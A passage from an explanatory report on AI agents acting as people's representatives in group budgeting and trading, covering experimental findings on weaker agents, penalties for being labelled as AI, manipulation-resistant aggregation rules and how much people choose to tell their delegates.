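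The paper does not report results separately for participants whose budget preferences put them in the minority. It compares satisfaction by gender, ethnicity, politics and personality, and most of these traits did not significantly predict which procedure people preferred. These comparisons don't show how people with minority preferences fared, because someone of any background can be the only supporter of a priority. The researchers also worded the four priorities to have roughly equal average support, which makes lopsided majorities less likely than in many real decisions. They plan to release their data, which should allow others to check whether supporters of unpopular priorities got their share of the budget.

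Satisfaction ratings may not reveal a loss of influence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In two of the four parallel markets, the company randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Yet people rated the deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews other early evidence that people with weaker agents get worse results, and mentions proposals to guarantee everyone a basic agent or to match agents of similar ability.

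Delegates may also lose influence just because people know they are AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can agree on a split. People made every decision, but the game labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less than those labelled human, and they earned less even when all three players agreed to the deal. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. The penalty was nearly twice as large in groups with two players labelled human as in groups with one, so the first people to send delegates might lose the most.

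### What people would tell their representatives

People who know how the process works may try to gain influence through the instructions they give their AI representatives. Averaging the budgets gives each person equal weight but rewards exaggeration. Suppose four people want 20% for UBI and a fifth wants 60%. The average is 28%, but if the fifth person asks for 100%, it rises to 36%, which is closer to what that person wants.

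Freeman and colleagues propose a rule called independent markets that removes this incentive. With five people and two priorities, it adds six fixed values (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%) to the five requests for a priority and takes the median of all eleven. In this example, UBI gets 20% whether the fifth person asks for 60% or 100%. With more priorities, the rule shifts the added values until the medians sum to 100%. If each of five people wants all the money to go to one priority, a priority with only one supporter still gets 20%.

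The independent markets rule has drawbacks when preferences are mixed. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two people both want 80% for the same priority but disagree about the rest, and the rule gives that priority only 60%. They also cite a proof that no rule can do all three of the following: prevent manipulation, satisfy Freeman and colleagues' proportionality condition, and always avoid outcomes that could be made better for someone without making anyone else worse off. When a budget must be divided into whole units, Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025), in *Discrete Budget Aggregation*, find that truthful voting is compatible with a weak form of proportionality but not with the stronger forms used in committee elections.

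Anthis and colleagues tested exaggeration by telling some representatives to wait for the first draft and then ask for more than their person wanted. If someone wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, their representative would demand 100%. In the Gemini run, this worked better than giving no percentages but no better than giving accurate ones. People therefore had little reason to lie about their preferred budget, though they did have reason to ask for a wordier and less cooperative representative.

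If everyone gave those instructions, the advantage would largely cancel out, but the discussion would probably get worse, and people unaware of the tactic would lose influence. Participants with less cooperative representatives had a stronger preference than the average participant for being represented over discussing directly, so people already seem drawn to assertive representatives. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each representative can speak, but have not tested this.

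Aggressive instructions do not help in every setting. Anthropic found that they had no significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale after accounting for the asking prices people had chosen, though an experiment with only 69 participants could have missed a modest effect. The format may also explain the difference, because a buyer can walk away from an aggressive seller, while the Policy Writer has to take account of every representative.

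People can also choose strategically how much to tell their representatives. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models this choice for two people whose preferences are points on a line. If a person with preference θ reveals a share α of their information, their representative's expected position is λ(α)θ + [1 − λ(α)]μ, where μ is the AI model's default position and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants the decision to be close to their own preference, but revealing more takes effort.

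People on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, because they have to counteract each other instead of relying on each other's effort. Suppose the default is 0 and the learning and cost functions are those from the paper's simulations. If both people want 3, each reveals two thirds of their information, and the decision is 2 even though they agree. If one wants 3 and the other −3, each reveals 89%, and the decision is 0, the same compromise they would reach by speaking for themselves.

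The model covers only two people, who can withhold information but not lie. Its finding that nobody reveals everything follows from the assumption that full disclosure is infinitely burdensome. Still, the incentive to rely on others is a concern for cohesive minorities, because all their delegates may move towards the default if each member expects the others to explain their shared preference. The risk is probably smaller for a budget with four priorities, because a person can state the whole preference in four numbers.
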